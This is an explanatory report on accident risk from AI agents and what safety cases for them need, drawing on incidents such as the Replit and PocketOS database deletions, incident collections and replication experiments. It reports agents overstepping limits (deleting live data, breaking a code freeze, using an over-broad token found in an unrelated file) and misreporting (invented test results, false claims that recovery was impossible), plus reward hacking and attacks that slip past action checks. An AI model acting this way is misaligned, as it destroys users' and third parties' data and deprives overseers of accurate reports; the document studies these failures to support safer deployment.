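# Accident risk from widely deployed AI agents, and what a safety case for deploying them would need

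## What is an AI agent accident, and what is a safety case?

An AI agent accident is harm that an AI agent causes and that neither its developer, nor its user, nor an attacker intended. For example, on 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do a routine job, renumbering pages, and Claude deleted his autumn syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. The files were recovered only because the storage service Dropbox keeps old versions, which Claude could not reach (Cross 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*).

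An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions to take through software tools and acts on the results with little or no human approval. Tens of millions of people now use agents to edit documents, write software, research questions and run errands online. A developer who releases an agent this widely needs some reason to think that accidents will be rare or mild enough to accept. In nuclear power and aviation, developers set out such reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It is still an open question what a safety case for agents in general use would have to contain.

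### Accident, misuse and attack

An accident is harm that nobody intended, which distinguishes it from misuse and attacks. In misuse, the user wants the harm, as when someone directs an agent to defraud a stranger. In an attack, an outsider redirects someone else's agent for the outsider's own purposes, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent will read. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, uses the terms "failure", "abuse" and "vulnerability" for nearly the same three categories, although its "failure" also covers an agent that does a job poorly and hurts nobody.

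Harm can be accidental even when nothing has malfunctioned. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause civilisation-scale harm, says of accidents in general that a system may carry out its assigned task effectively and still cause what its designers were trying to avoid.

In practice, accidents can be hard to separate from misuse and attacks. For example, a sales manager might tell an agent to get hold of a rival's price list "however you can", and the agent might log in to the rival's site with a password it finds in an old email. The manager did not ask for a break-in and may be horrified by it, but was careless about the means. Whether this is an accident or misuse depends on how much a user must foresee before the harm counts as intended. Similarly, an installation guide written for new computers might tell readers to empty a certain folder first, and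 an agent might follow it on a computer where that folder holds three years of somebody's work. This is an accident because there is no attacker, but it otherwise works exactly as an attack with planted instructions would.

The distinction between accidents and attacks still affects what a developer has to prove. Accidents happen in ordinary use, so records of ordinary use are evidence about them. Those records would not reveal the weaknesses an attacker looks for, because ordinary use never exposes them.

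A harm that nobody intended can still be preventable. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The company that developed the model could have made it more reliable. The deployer, the company that built the shopping assistant on top of the model, could have required approval for purchases. The user could have withheld their credit card, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can blame the others. Third parties, who neither built the agent nor chose to use it, are in a weaker position because they could not have taken most of these precautions. Baude's students would have been third parties if the syllabus had been permanently lost.

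### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a model, today usually a large language model, which takes in text (and often images) and produces text. Tools turn some of that text into actions, such as running a command on a computer, opening a web page or sending an email. Permissions determine which files, accounts and money the tools can access. The agent runs in a loop. The model processes the request and selects an action, then a tool carries it out and returns a result, such as a list of files or an error message. The model uses the result to select the next action, and the loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete. The loop doesn't require a person to check the steps in between, and the model gets information about the state of the world only from what the tools return.

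A case from September 2026, which the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA described in *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), shows how the loop can go wrong while every step looks normal. A developer of software for analysing stock-option data told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy certain files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The agent did ten jobs of this sort without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. When the agent cleared out the old copy, it did not recognise the pointers and followed them, deleting about 55,550 files. Some 7,300 of these were meant to be deleted, but 48,218 belonged to the working environment. The agent also destroyed the stored history from which the developer could have restored them. The deletion took 103 seconds by Cross's account, and the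 agent reported that it had broken something only afterwards. Safety engineers would call the pointers a hazard, a feature of the situation that can turn an ordinary action into harm.

How much of the loop a person sees varies widely between products. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user. Its running example is a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

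- At level 1 the user is an operator. The user plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code.
- At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, they divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any moment.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and works for long stretches and comes back for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can pause it and ask for changes but may have no way of taking the controls.
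- At level 4 the user approves, and at level 5 the user only observes.

Commercial products have moved towards the upper end. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, an always-available assistant with its own cloud computer and browser that keeps working when its owner is not watching. *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, gives the example of an owner who is preparing a product launch when a competitor releases something similar after hours. The owner phones the agent, asks it to rework the launch plan and materials, and finds them finished the next morning.

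Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is and from what they call agency, which depends on the tools it has. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with access to everything may ask before each step. Permissions limit what a mistake can affect, and requiring approval gives someone a chance to catch the mistake first. Approval is the weaker protection when the request doesn't reveal the danger. For example, if Claude Code had asked whether it should clear the old test copy, the developer might well have said yes.

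### Narrow systems and reach

Companies were running automated systems that could hurt people long before AI agents existed, and most of what engineers know about proving safety comes from those systems. A narrow system is an automated system built for one kind of task in a defined setting, such as a driverless taxi service. Shavit and colleagues break "agenticness" into four components: how complex and varied a system's goals are, how complex its environment is, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how far it works without supervision. A driverless taxi works with little supervision in complex city traffic, but its goal is always to take a passenger from one place to another by road. It therefore differs from a general-purpose agent in the range of its goals rather than in its independence from humans. The taxi's developer can describe the job before the first ride, whereas the developer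 of a general-purpose agent doesn't know the job until a user types it in, and the agent then works with that user's folders, accounts and passwords.

Reach here means how many people, organisations and systems agents can affect. It depends on the number of agents and what each is permitted to do. A million agents that can only read their users' calendars may have less reach than a few that can change a bank's payment system.

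### The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Researchers were classifying accidents of this sort years before AI agents were in general use. In 2016, public discussion of AI accidents was mostly about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei, Olah and colleagues thought that such extreme scenarios invited imprecise speculation, and that ordinary machine learning already offered problems researchers could study through experiments. Their paper that year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describes an accident as a situation in which a human designer had a certain objective or task in mind, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". The paper excludes security and deliberate abuse, which it treats as neighbouring fields.

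Their five problems, each with the paper's example of a robot that cleans offices, were these:

- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way through the room.
- Avoiding reward hacking: the robot, which earns its reward for seeing no mess, switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot must treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, although it cannot ask about every object.
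- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but must not try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift: the robot learned its habits in an office and now has to clean a factory floor.

Baude's lost notes look most like a side effect. The task concerned page numbers, and keeping the files was one of many requirements that went unstated because they seemed obvious. The paper explains why a designer cannot state them all. The designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but there are endlessly many other things it could break. The September deletion also partly resembles distributional shift, because a routine that had worked ten times failed on an unusual arrangement of folders. The definition is dated in assuming that the designer has the task in mind. With a general-purpose agent, the user usually does, and the designer never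 hears of it.

Amodei and colleagues anticipated the present concern with permissions when they suggested that a robot might avoid not only side effects but also positions where it could easily cause them. For example, it might not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. To measure this potential for influence, they considered "empowerment", the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible future actions and its possible future states. (Mutual information measures, in bits, how much you learn about one quantity by knowing another.) But empowerment doesn't account for how large an action's effects are. An agent that can only press or not press a button cutting the electricity to a million homes has one bit of empowerment, because it has two options. Estimating an agent's reach by counting its permissions has the same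 flaw.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* named three trends that would make accidents a larger concern: the promise of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards; more complex agents and environments; and growing autonomy. It argued that a system that only makes recommendations can do relatively little harm, whereas one that directly controls, say, an industrial process can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. It called small accidents "a very concrete threat" and the risk of larger ones "more difficult to gauge", though serious enough to justify a principled approach instead of case-by-case fixes. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), matched three of the five problems with real deployments and looked for aspects of each that a taxonomy of technical design errors leaves out.

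### What a safety case is

In energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies used to show that something was safe by showing that it followed specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without examining whether its own plant was safe as a whole. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the safety case to this dispute. Under a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. The argument has to be about outcomes, so having tested the system with the best available methods is not enough by itself. Normally the developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether the system may go ahead.

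The main parts are a claim about safety, an argument for the claim, evidence for the argument, and an operating context, meaning the users, tasks, permissions and surroundings for which all this should hold. A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undo a claim. Here is a miniature safety case for an agent that edits documents, with invented numbers:

- Claim and operating context: when the agent works in a cloud folder that keeps old versions for 30 days, it will not cause the permanent loss of a document.
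- Argument and evidence: the agent has no permission to touch the old versions, and in 10,000 trial deletions testers restored every document within the 30 days.
- Defeater: some folders may be pointers to files elsewhere on the user's computer, where nothing keeps old versions.

The defeater shows that the evidence doesn't cover a situation some users will be in, not that the agent is dangerous. The developer can answer it by adding a safeguard and running new tests, or by narrowing the context to folders without pointers. The second option also requires a way to keep the agent out of folders that have them.

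Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a leading AI system that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the system could not cause such an event even if it tried, and the evidence is tests of dangerous capabilities. They present the case as an illustration and do not claim that it would suffice. The same kind of argument can hardly be used for accidents like Baude's, because people want the agent to edit their documents, and an agent that can edit a folder of documents can also ruin it.

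Critics say safety cases create a false sense of assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write and review. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence on whether they do, as Buhl and colleagues concede.

### How widely people use agents

Buhl and colleagues had in mind an operating context of widespread deployment, with many users free to ask for anything. By late 2026 that describes agents too. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had more than 5 million weekly users on 2 June, about a fifth of them knowledge workers outside software development, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). On 21 July, Codex and ChatGPT Work, a new agent for general office tasks, together had 10 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). Ten weeks later they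 had over 35 million, and 2.5 million businesses were using some OpenAI product, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Agent use could still grow a lot, since OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users for all the company's services, more than thirty times as many as the agents have.

People are also giving agents more work at a time. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed Codex usage data in *The Shift to Agentic AI* and found that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

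Firms are moving more slowly. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% said their organisation was scaling up agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

The user counts cover one developer, and Anthropic, Google and others also have agents, so the total is higher. Calculating an accident rate also requires the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which an accident could have happened. Counting users doesn't measure this, because a weekly user may give an agent one small task or leave several running all night.

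## What accidents have AI agents caused so far?

In two of the best-documented agent accidents, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. In each case the customer published a detailed account, and the company running the platform confirmed the deletion. Three research groups have gathered hundreds of incidents from public reports. Their collections show what kinds of accident happen, but not how often.

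### Replit, July 2025

Replit builds apps from descriptions in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of business-software companies, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows his posts. On 17 July Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false test reports.

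The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software, and the project's instruction file required explicit permission for any change. According to the agent's messages, which Lemkin posted as screenshots, the database then appeared empty, and the agent ran a database command without asking. The command wiped the live records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

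The agent could reach the live data because Replit used a single database for testing and for the finished app. SaaStr admits that Lemkin's team had not realised this. The freeze didn't protect the data because it was only an instruction to the model, and Replit had no way of enforcing it. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. When Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it almost immediately.

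The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database because every earlier version was gone. He tried anyway and succeeded. SaaStr describes the false statement as part of an attempt to conceal the deletion, but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so ignorance would explain it equally well. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of what led to the command, because the model produced it in response to Lemkin's request for an explanation.

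The lasting damage seems to have been modest. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the deleted data was real but belonged to a demonstration app, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. According to SaaStr, 100 hours was the time spent on the app before the deletion, so some of that work probably survived. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", according to Fortune (2025). He announced separate databases for testing and live use, better tools for restoring data, and a mode that lets users plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

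### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted a storage volume belonging to PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that PocketOS's founder, Crane, published the next day, describes the accident. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix this by deleting the volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

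To do this, the agent needed an access token, a kind of password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account. The volume turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to erase the backups too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

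On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Both the firms and their customers were third parties. PocketOS restored the old copy, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane wrote his post, he believed that three months of data might be permanently lost. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website could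 undo this within 48 hours, but a request sent directly by a program, as the agent's was, took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious. They agree that this token had far more access than its purpose required.

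PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. The rule it quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting cloud storage is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover this deletion, although its purpose did.

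### What the collections show

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched incident databases, security advisories, press reports, court records and other sources, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates. Every record must have a source and a word-for-word supporting quotation.

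Many of these records are not accidents, and in many nobody was harmed. For example, researchers showed in June 2025 that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry includes this but does not count it as realised harm, because no harm to a customer was documented. In 336 records, a generative system (one built on a model that produces text or other content) took the action itself, and 81 of those involved realised harm. Most of the rest are weaknesses that researchers found and reported, or attacks they demonstrated.

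The full catalogue lists 92 "safety failures", events with no attacker, and 87 of them did harm. The total overstates the number of AI agent failures, because nearly half of the 92 involve physical machines that use no generative AI. In the paper's breakdown, 38 of the 336 records of generative agents are safety failures, 34 of them harmful. Another 56 are real-world attacks or attempted attacks, 44 of them harmful.

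The registry's 487 records all lack information on which tools the agent had access to, and for 390 of them the sources don't show how any safeguard performed. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have affected what they collected and how they classified it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies damage to files in more detail. It covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, 205 of them from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. It excludes cases in which the user explicitly requested the destructive action. Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way of attacking an agent, and 83 describe a flaw with no demonstrated effect. The paper analyses consequences in the first two groups, which total 207 reports. The percentages below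 leave out reports that lack the relevant information.

- Action: agents wrote over or corrupted files in 44% of reports, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. In 42% the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on.
- Reaction: in 68% the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results.
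- Recovery: in 40% the loss was permanent, either of everything affected (23%) or of part of it (17%). Recovery was easy in 31% and took substantial effort in 29%.

The model contributed to the problem in 168 of the 290 reports, and the harness, the software that carries out the model's commands, contributed in 218. Many reports involved both. The model's most common mistake was taking an action that didn't match what the user wanted. One agent deleted files that it was supposed to archive. Another tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder. In 28 reports, the harness had dropped the user's instruction from the model's working text when shortening a long session, so even a model that followed every instruction it could see would have failed.

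Zhong and colleagues think agents often fail to notice damage because a command's output doesn't show everything the command changed. To test a remedy, they built a file system that shows an agent the effects of each command and lets it undo them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using the system noticed and reversed the damage. In the other 3, the damage looked like part of the job, but the system still held the changes back until the user could review them. The test was small and the system's designers ran it themselves, but it suggests that better feedback would help agents catch many accidents they now miss.

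Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of harm in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, and checked 950 candidates against the original reports. They kept 695 incidents in which a deployed agent caused harm through its interaction with people, and sorted these into 12 failure modes. One incident can belong to several modes.

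The most common failure mode, with 261 incidents, is "boundary violation", in which the agent does more than the user thought they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The second most common, with 224 incidents, is "unclear provenance", which mostly covers content whose origin people couldn't tell, such as newspaper articles that ChatGPT had made up. Wang and colleagues define agents broadly enough to include such cases, as well as an Alexa speaker that played loud music at two in the morning. They classed 453 incidents as low autonomy because the user was involved at every step. The 242 high-autonomy incidents are closer to what happened at Replit and PocketOS.

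All 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy, but they look different at each. When a user loses control at low autonomy, typically a chatbot won't drop a subject. At high autonomy, the agent might ignore a limit set in advance, as Replit's did, or carry on after the user tells it to stop, as an agent built on OpenClaw did while deleting its user's emails. High-autonomy failures also reach people who never used the agent. Amazon's Kiro agent, which an engineer had assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The agent from Lovable, a service for building apps, wrote an access check that let in people it should have blocked, and the fault ended up in more than 170 apps.

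Wang and colleagues conclude that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model. The cases fit this, but we can't test it properly with incident reports because they rarely cover the same model doing the same task under two different set-ups.

### Reports that turn out to be wrong

Some accidents blamed on agents may not involve an agent. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, relying on unnamed sources, reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to a server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) presented the agent's role as fact in its headline. By the end of the day, the story had appeared in English in articles such as *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026).

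The broadcaster, TV4, denied it. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed human error and a failed backup. She said that the cause was "not AI" and that no agent had "acted independently", but Landymore thought this still didn't rule out AI involvement. TV4's investigation then found that a person had made the mistake and that no AI was involved, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The raw footage survived, but editors had to edit the season again, and the premiere moved from November to 2027. TV4 is not a neutral party, but an investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources. An agent's accident could also be misreported as human error, since a company embarrassed by its agent could blame an employee.

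Accurate early reports can also go out of date. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" and the deletion of all backups. The entry is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced the recovery. Anyone using it to count permanent losses would wrongly include this incident. The entry also reports a 30-hour outage, a figure that seems to come from how long Crane had been waiting for Railway's answer when he wrote his post.

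### Why the records give no accident rate

The collections contain only accidents that somebody made public, so calculating an accident rate from them requires not only the exposure but also the share of accidents that become public:

accident rate = public accidents ÷ (share of accidents that become public × exposure)

Nobody knows how many tasks agents carry out or what share of their accidents becomes public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 accidents become public in a year in which agents carry out a billion tasks. The accident rate is one per million tasks if one accident in ten becomes public, but one per thousand if only one in 10,000 does. Without knowing either quantity, we can't tell whether a rise in public accidents means that agents have become more dangerous, that people use them more, or that people report more accidents.

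The collections' own figures suggest that they miss many accidents. The registry has 38 accidents with generative agents over more than four years. Zhong and colleagues found 158 cases of confirmed harm in about two years by looking only at files. Few of these are likely to be attacks, since planted instructions played a part in only 21 of their 290 reports. Wang and colleagues found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in one of their two sources and 16 in the other, but only six appeared in both. They also checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents in those two sources alone.

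The accidents that become public are not a random sample. Programmers on GitHub are used to reporting faults, while an office worker whose agent spoils a spreadsheet may tell nobody. Someone who restores a file in a minute has little reason to write about it, so the true share of permanent losses is probably below 40%. But people also can't report damage they never notice, which makes it hard to interpret Zhong and colleagues' finding that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases. Comparing products, like estimating overall rates, requires knowing how much people used them. The file study has 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about OpenAI's Codex, but these counts alone don't show which is safer.

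The registry also seems to show that autonomy makes agents much more harmful. Among its 336 records of generative agents, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. But the groups also differ in how their cases came to light:

| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | With realised harm | Disclosed or demonstrated by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
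| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 76 (92%) |
| Asks for approval | 25 | 2 (8%) | 23 (92%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 117 (69%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 26 (44%) |

Researchers usually report a weakness before it has harmed anyone, whereas accidents usually become public because someone was harmed. A group with many research findings will therefore show little harm, however dangerous its agents are in use. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every group had the same mix of sources, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no clear trend. The adjusted figure for agents that ask for approval depends heavily on three cases, so the lack of a trend doesn't show that autonomy is harmless.

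## What makes an agent's mistake do serious damage?

Incident reports alone can't show whether the model or its surroundings made an accident serious. Two experiments from November 2026 test this. One rebuilds reported incidents with and without the feature blamed for the harm. The other has agents work in databases that differ in what an agent can do and what its owner can undo. In both, the damage depended heavily on things outside the model, such as permissions and backups, though some models also made far fewer harmful mistakes than others.

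### Rebuilding incidents with and without the hazard

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, treat an incident report as a claim about cause and effect that an experiment can test. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds the incident offline with invented data, next to a control that is meant to be identical except that it lacks the hazard blamed in the report. A model attempts the task several times in each version. A program then inspects the files, accounts or messages to decide whether the harm occurred, so the agent's own account doesn't count. The effect of the hazard is the difference between two rates:

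effect of the hazard = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

In the Replit replication, the agent has to repair a broken search function during a code freeze. The natural way to check the repair is to run the app's tests, which first recreate a table of executives. In the version with the hazard, the tests use the live database, so running them wipes 1,206 records, while in the control they use a temporary database. Agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions. Results varied widely between models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records, even in 60 further runs. The replication also differs from the original incident, in which the agent ran a database command directly, according to the messages Lemkin posted.

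The team built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran each on five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, usually three times per version. Depending on the model, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. On the 63 replications that gave usable results for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, it did harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. These figures are not accident rates for ordinary use, because every session with the hazard was built around a trap that most tasks don't contain.

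ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm at least once in 96 of the 108 replications, or 89%. The five recent models account for only 57 of these. Another 23 worked only with older or weaker models, and 16 only after the team revised the replication, for example by giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail the report had left out. The 89% therefore measures how often the team could get some model to repeat the harm, and recent models seem to have stopped making many of those mistakes.

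Of the 72 incidents in the collection that harmed someone in practice, 62 involved no attacker. Most often the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or the wrong amount of money (23 incidents), or took a drastic step that a human process would have required someone to confirm (21). The usual defences against attacks are designed to detect planted instructions, and these incidents contained none. In the replications, all five models also did more harm without an attacker than when they read planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker and in none of the 138 sessions with planted instructions.

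### Which protections worked

The agents often failed to recognise a hazard even when they had the information to do so. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent had already read something that showed the hazard. In all 164, the agent acted without first naming the hazard in its text.

For each model, Wang, Alam and colleagues took the 7 to 11 replications in which it failed most consistently and changed one thing at a time to see what would help. The notes in the table appeared after every tool result.

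| Change | Sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note of the same length as the full warning | 83% to 98% |
| Note giving the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| Note giving the hazard and its consequence | 1 in 40 sessions to 62% |
| User's message repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A safe method exists, but the task doesn't mention it | 67% to 100% |
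| The task names the safe method | 17% to 60% |

Agents became more careful when they got a specific warning, for example that running the tests would wipe the live database. The neutral note did not have this effect, so interruption alone was not the cause. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, found a similar pattern. The agents refused a harmful action when the harm was stated, but often went ahead when the evidence was only on a page they had opened. With DeepSeek's model, 39% to 87% of runs ended in the harmful action, depending on where the decisive fact was, even though the page containing it had loaded in every run.

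Specific warnings require somebody to know about the hazard first, and a developer who knew that a customer's tests ran on live data could have the customer separate the two instead. Warnings are more useful for hazards that software can detect automatically, such as empty placeholder files or a folder that points somewhere else. But they don't prevent all of the harm. In 22 of 49 harmful sessions with DeepSeek's model and 15 of 49 with Gemini, no change to the text the agent read, including a warning just before the harmful step, cut the harm in half.

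The team also tested protections that sit outside the model, most of them taken from the incident reports or from the companies' own fixes:

- Checks on individual actions, such as lists of forbidden commands and spending limits, let harm through in 26 of 730 sessions. When the team kept the harmful action but changed its form, this rose to 98 of 352, because many checks only matched the text of an action.
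- Data-flow tracking, which records where data came from and restricts where it can go, allowed no harm in 141 sessions and harm in 3 of 62 when the team tried to get around it.
- Asking a simulated user to confirm actions prevented all harm in 135 sessions. The team didn't try to get around this one, and the simulated user approved only what the task required, which real users often fail to do.

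### The same mistakes in different databases

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) first used a script instead of an AI agent to make 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or changing every row instead of a few, in four widely used databases. Without a backup, 68 of the 80 applicable combinations of mistake and database permanently destroyed protected records. With the minimum backup that each database's makers recommend, none did. The test favored backups because the team made each one just before the mistake. In real use, restoring an old backup can lose all the work done since, unless the database also keeps a log of changes.

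The second part used live agents in nine databases. Their tasks contained hazards that the instructions didn't mention. For example, one user says the disk is 95% full and asks the agent to free space, and another asks it to clean up the staging data, which is a test copy. The agents ran on six small models that fit on a laptop. The main results come from four of these models, with 432 trials per database for each level of permissions.

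With default settings, agents destroyed protected records about as often in Cassandra (62 trials) as in MySQL (66 trials). The team could undo all 62 losses in Cassandra, which automatically saves a copy before it empties or deletes a table, but none of the losses in MySQL. MySQL normally keeps a log that might have helped, but the team's set-up had cleared it, so the comparison is between configurations and doesn't show that one product is safer.

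The experiment has other weaknesses. It didn't include the most capable models or any commercial agent, and the team added the recovery test for Cassandra after seeing its first results. The team discloses that it makes a database tool.

### What determines the severity

Restricting permissions limits the damage when the job doesn't require the dangerous action. In the database Valkey, agents with default permissions lost original records in 48 of 432 trials, nearly all by wiping a whole database at once. With a restricted account that couldn't do this, they lost none. In PostgreSQL, agents lost original records in 21 trials with either account. The restricted account stopped them from deleting tables, but they could still delete rows, which ordinary work requires. Baude's notes were lost in a similar way, since the job required editing access.

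A backup gives little protection if the agent can delete it too, and PocketOS briefly feared this had happened. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss under default permissions, the agent destroyed only a backup copy stored beside the original table. In most of these, the user had told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the backup was not on it. The original records survived, so nobody would have noticed a problem until they needed the copy.

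A small mistake does more damage when testing and live use share a system. In the Valkey set-up, every connection started in the live data, and an agent had to switch to the staging data before cleaning it. In 23 trials, agents skipped this step and wiped the live data with a command meant for staging. In the databases that use SQL, a common query language, skipping the step would have made the command fail, because the agents' sessions didn't start inside the live data.

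A mistake does more damage if it becomes permanent before anyone notices it. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which left no time to intervene, but Railway's 48-hour delay would have left plenty. ClickHouse, another database in the experiment, keeps deleted tables for eight minutes by default. This helped cut permanent losses from 68 trials to 17, but the team ran the recovery within seconds. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of file accidents. In 10% of those that mention when users noticed the harm, they noticed only later, and an eight-minute window would often be too short.

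Software can also make some normally final actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues designed a file system that holds an agent's changes back for review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with it as without it (99%), and interrupted the user less. But once someone has read a secret or an email that an agent sent, nothing can undo that, so the protection has to come before the agent sends it.

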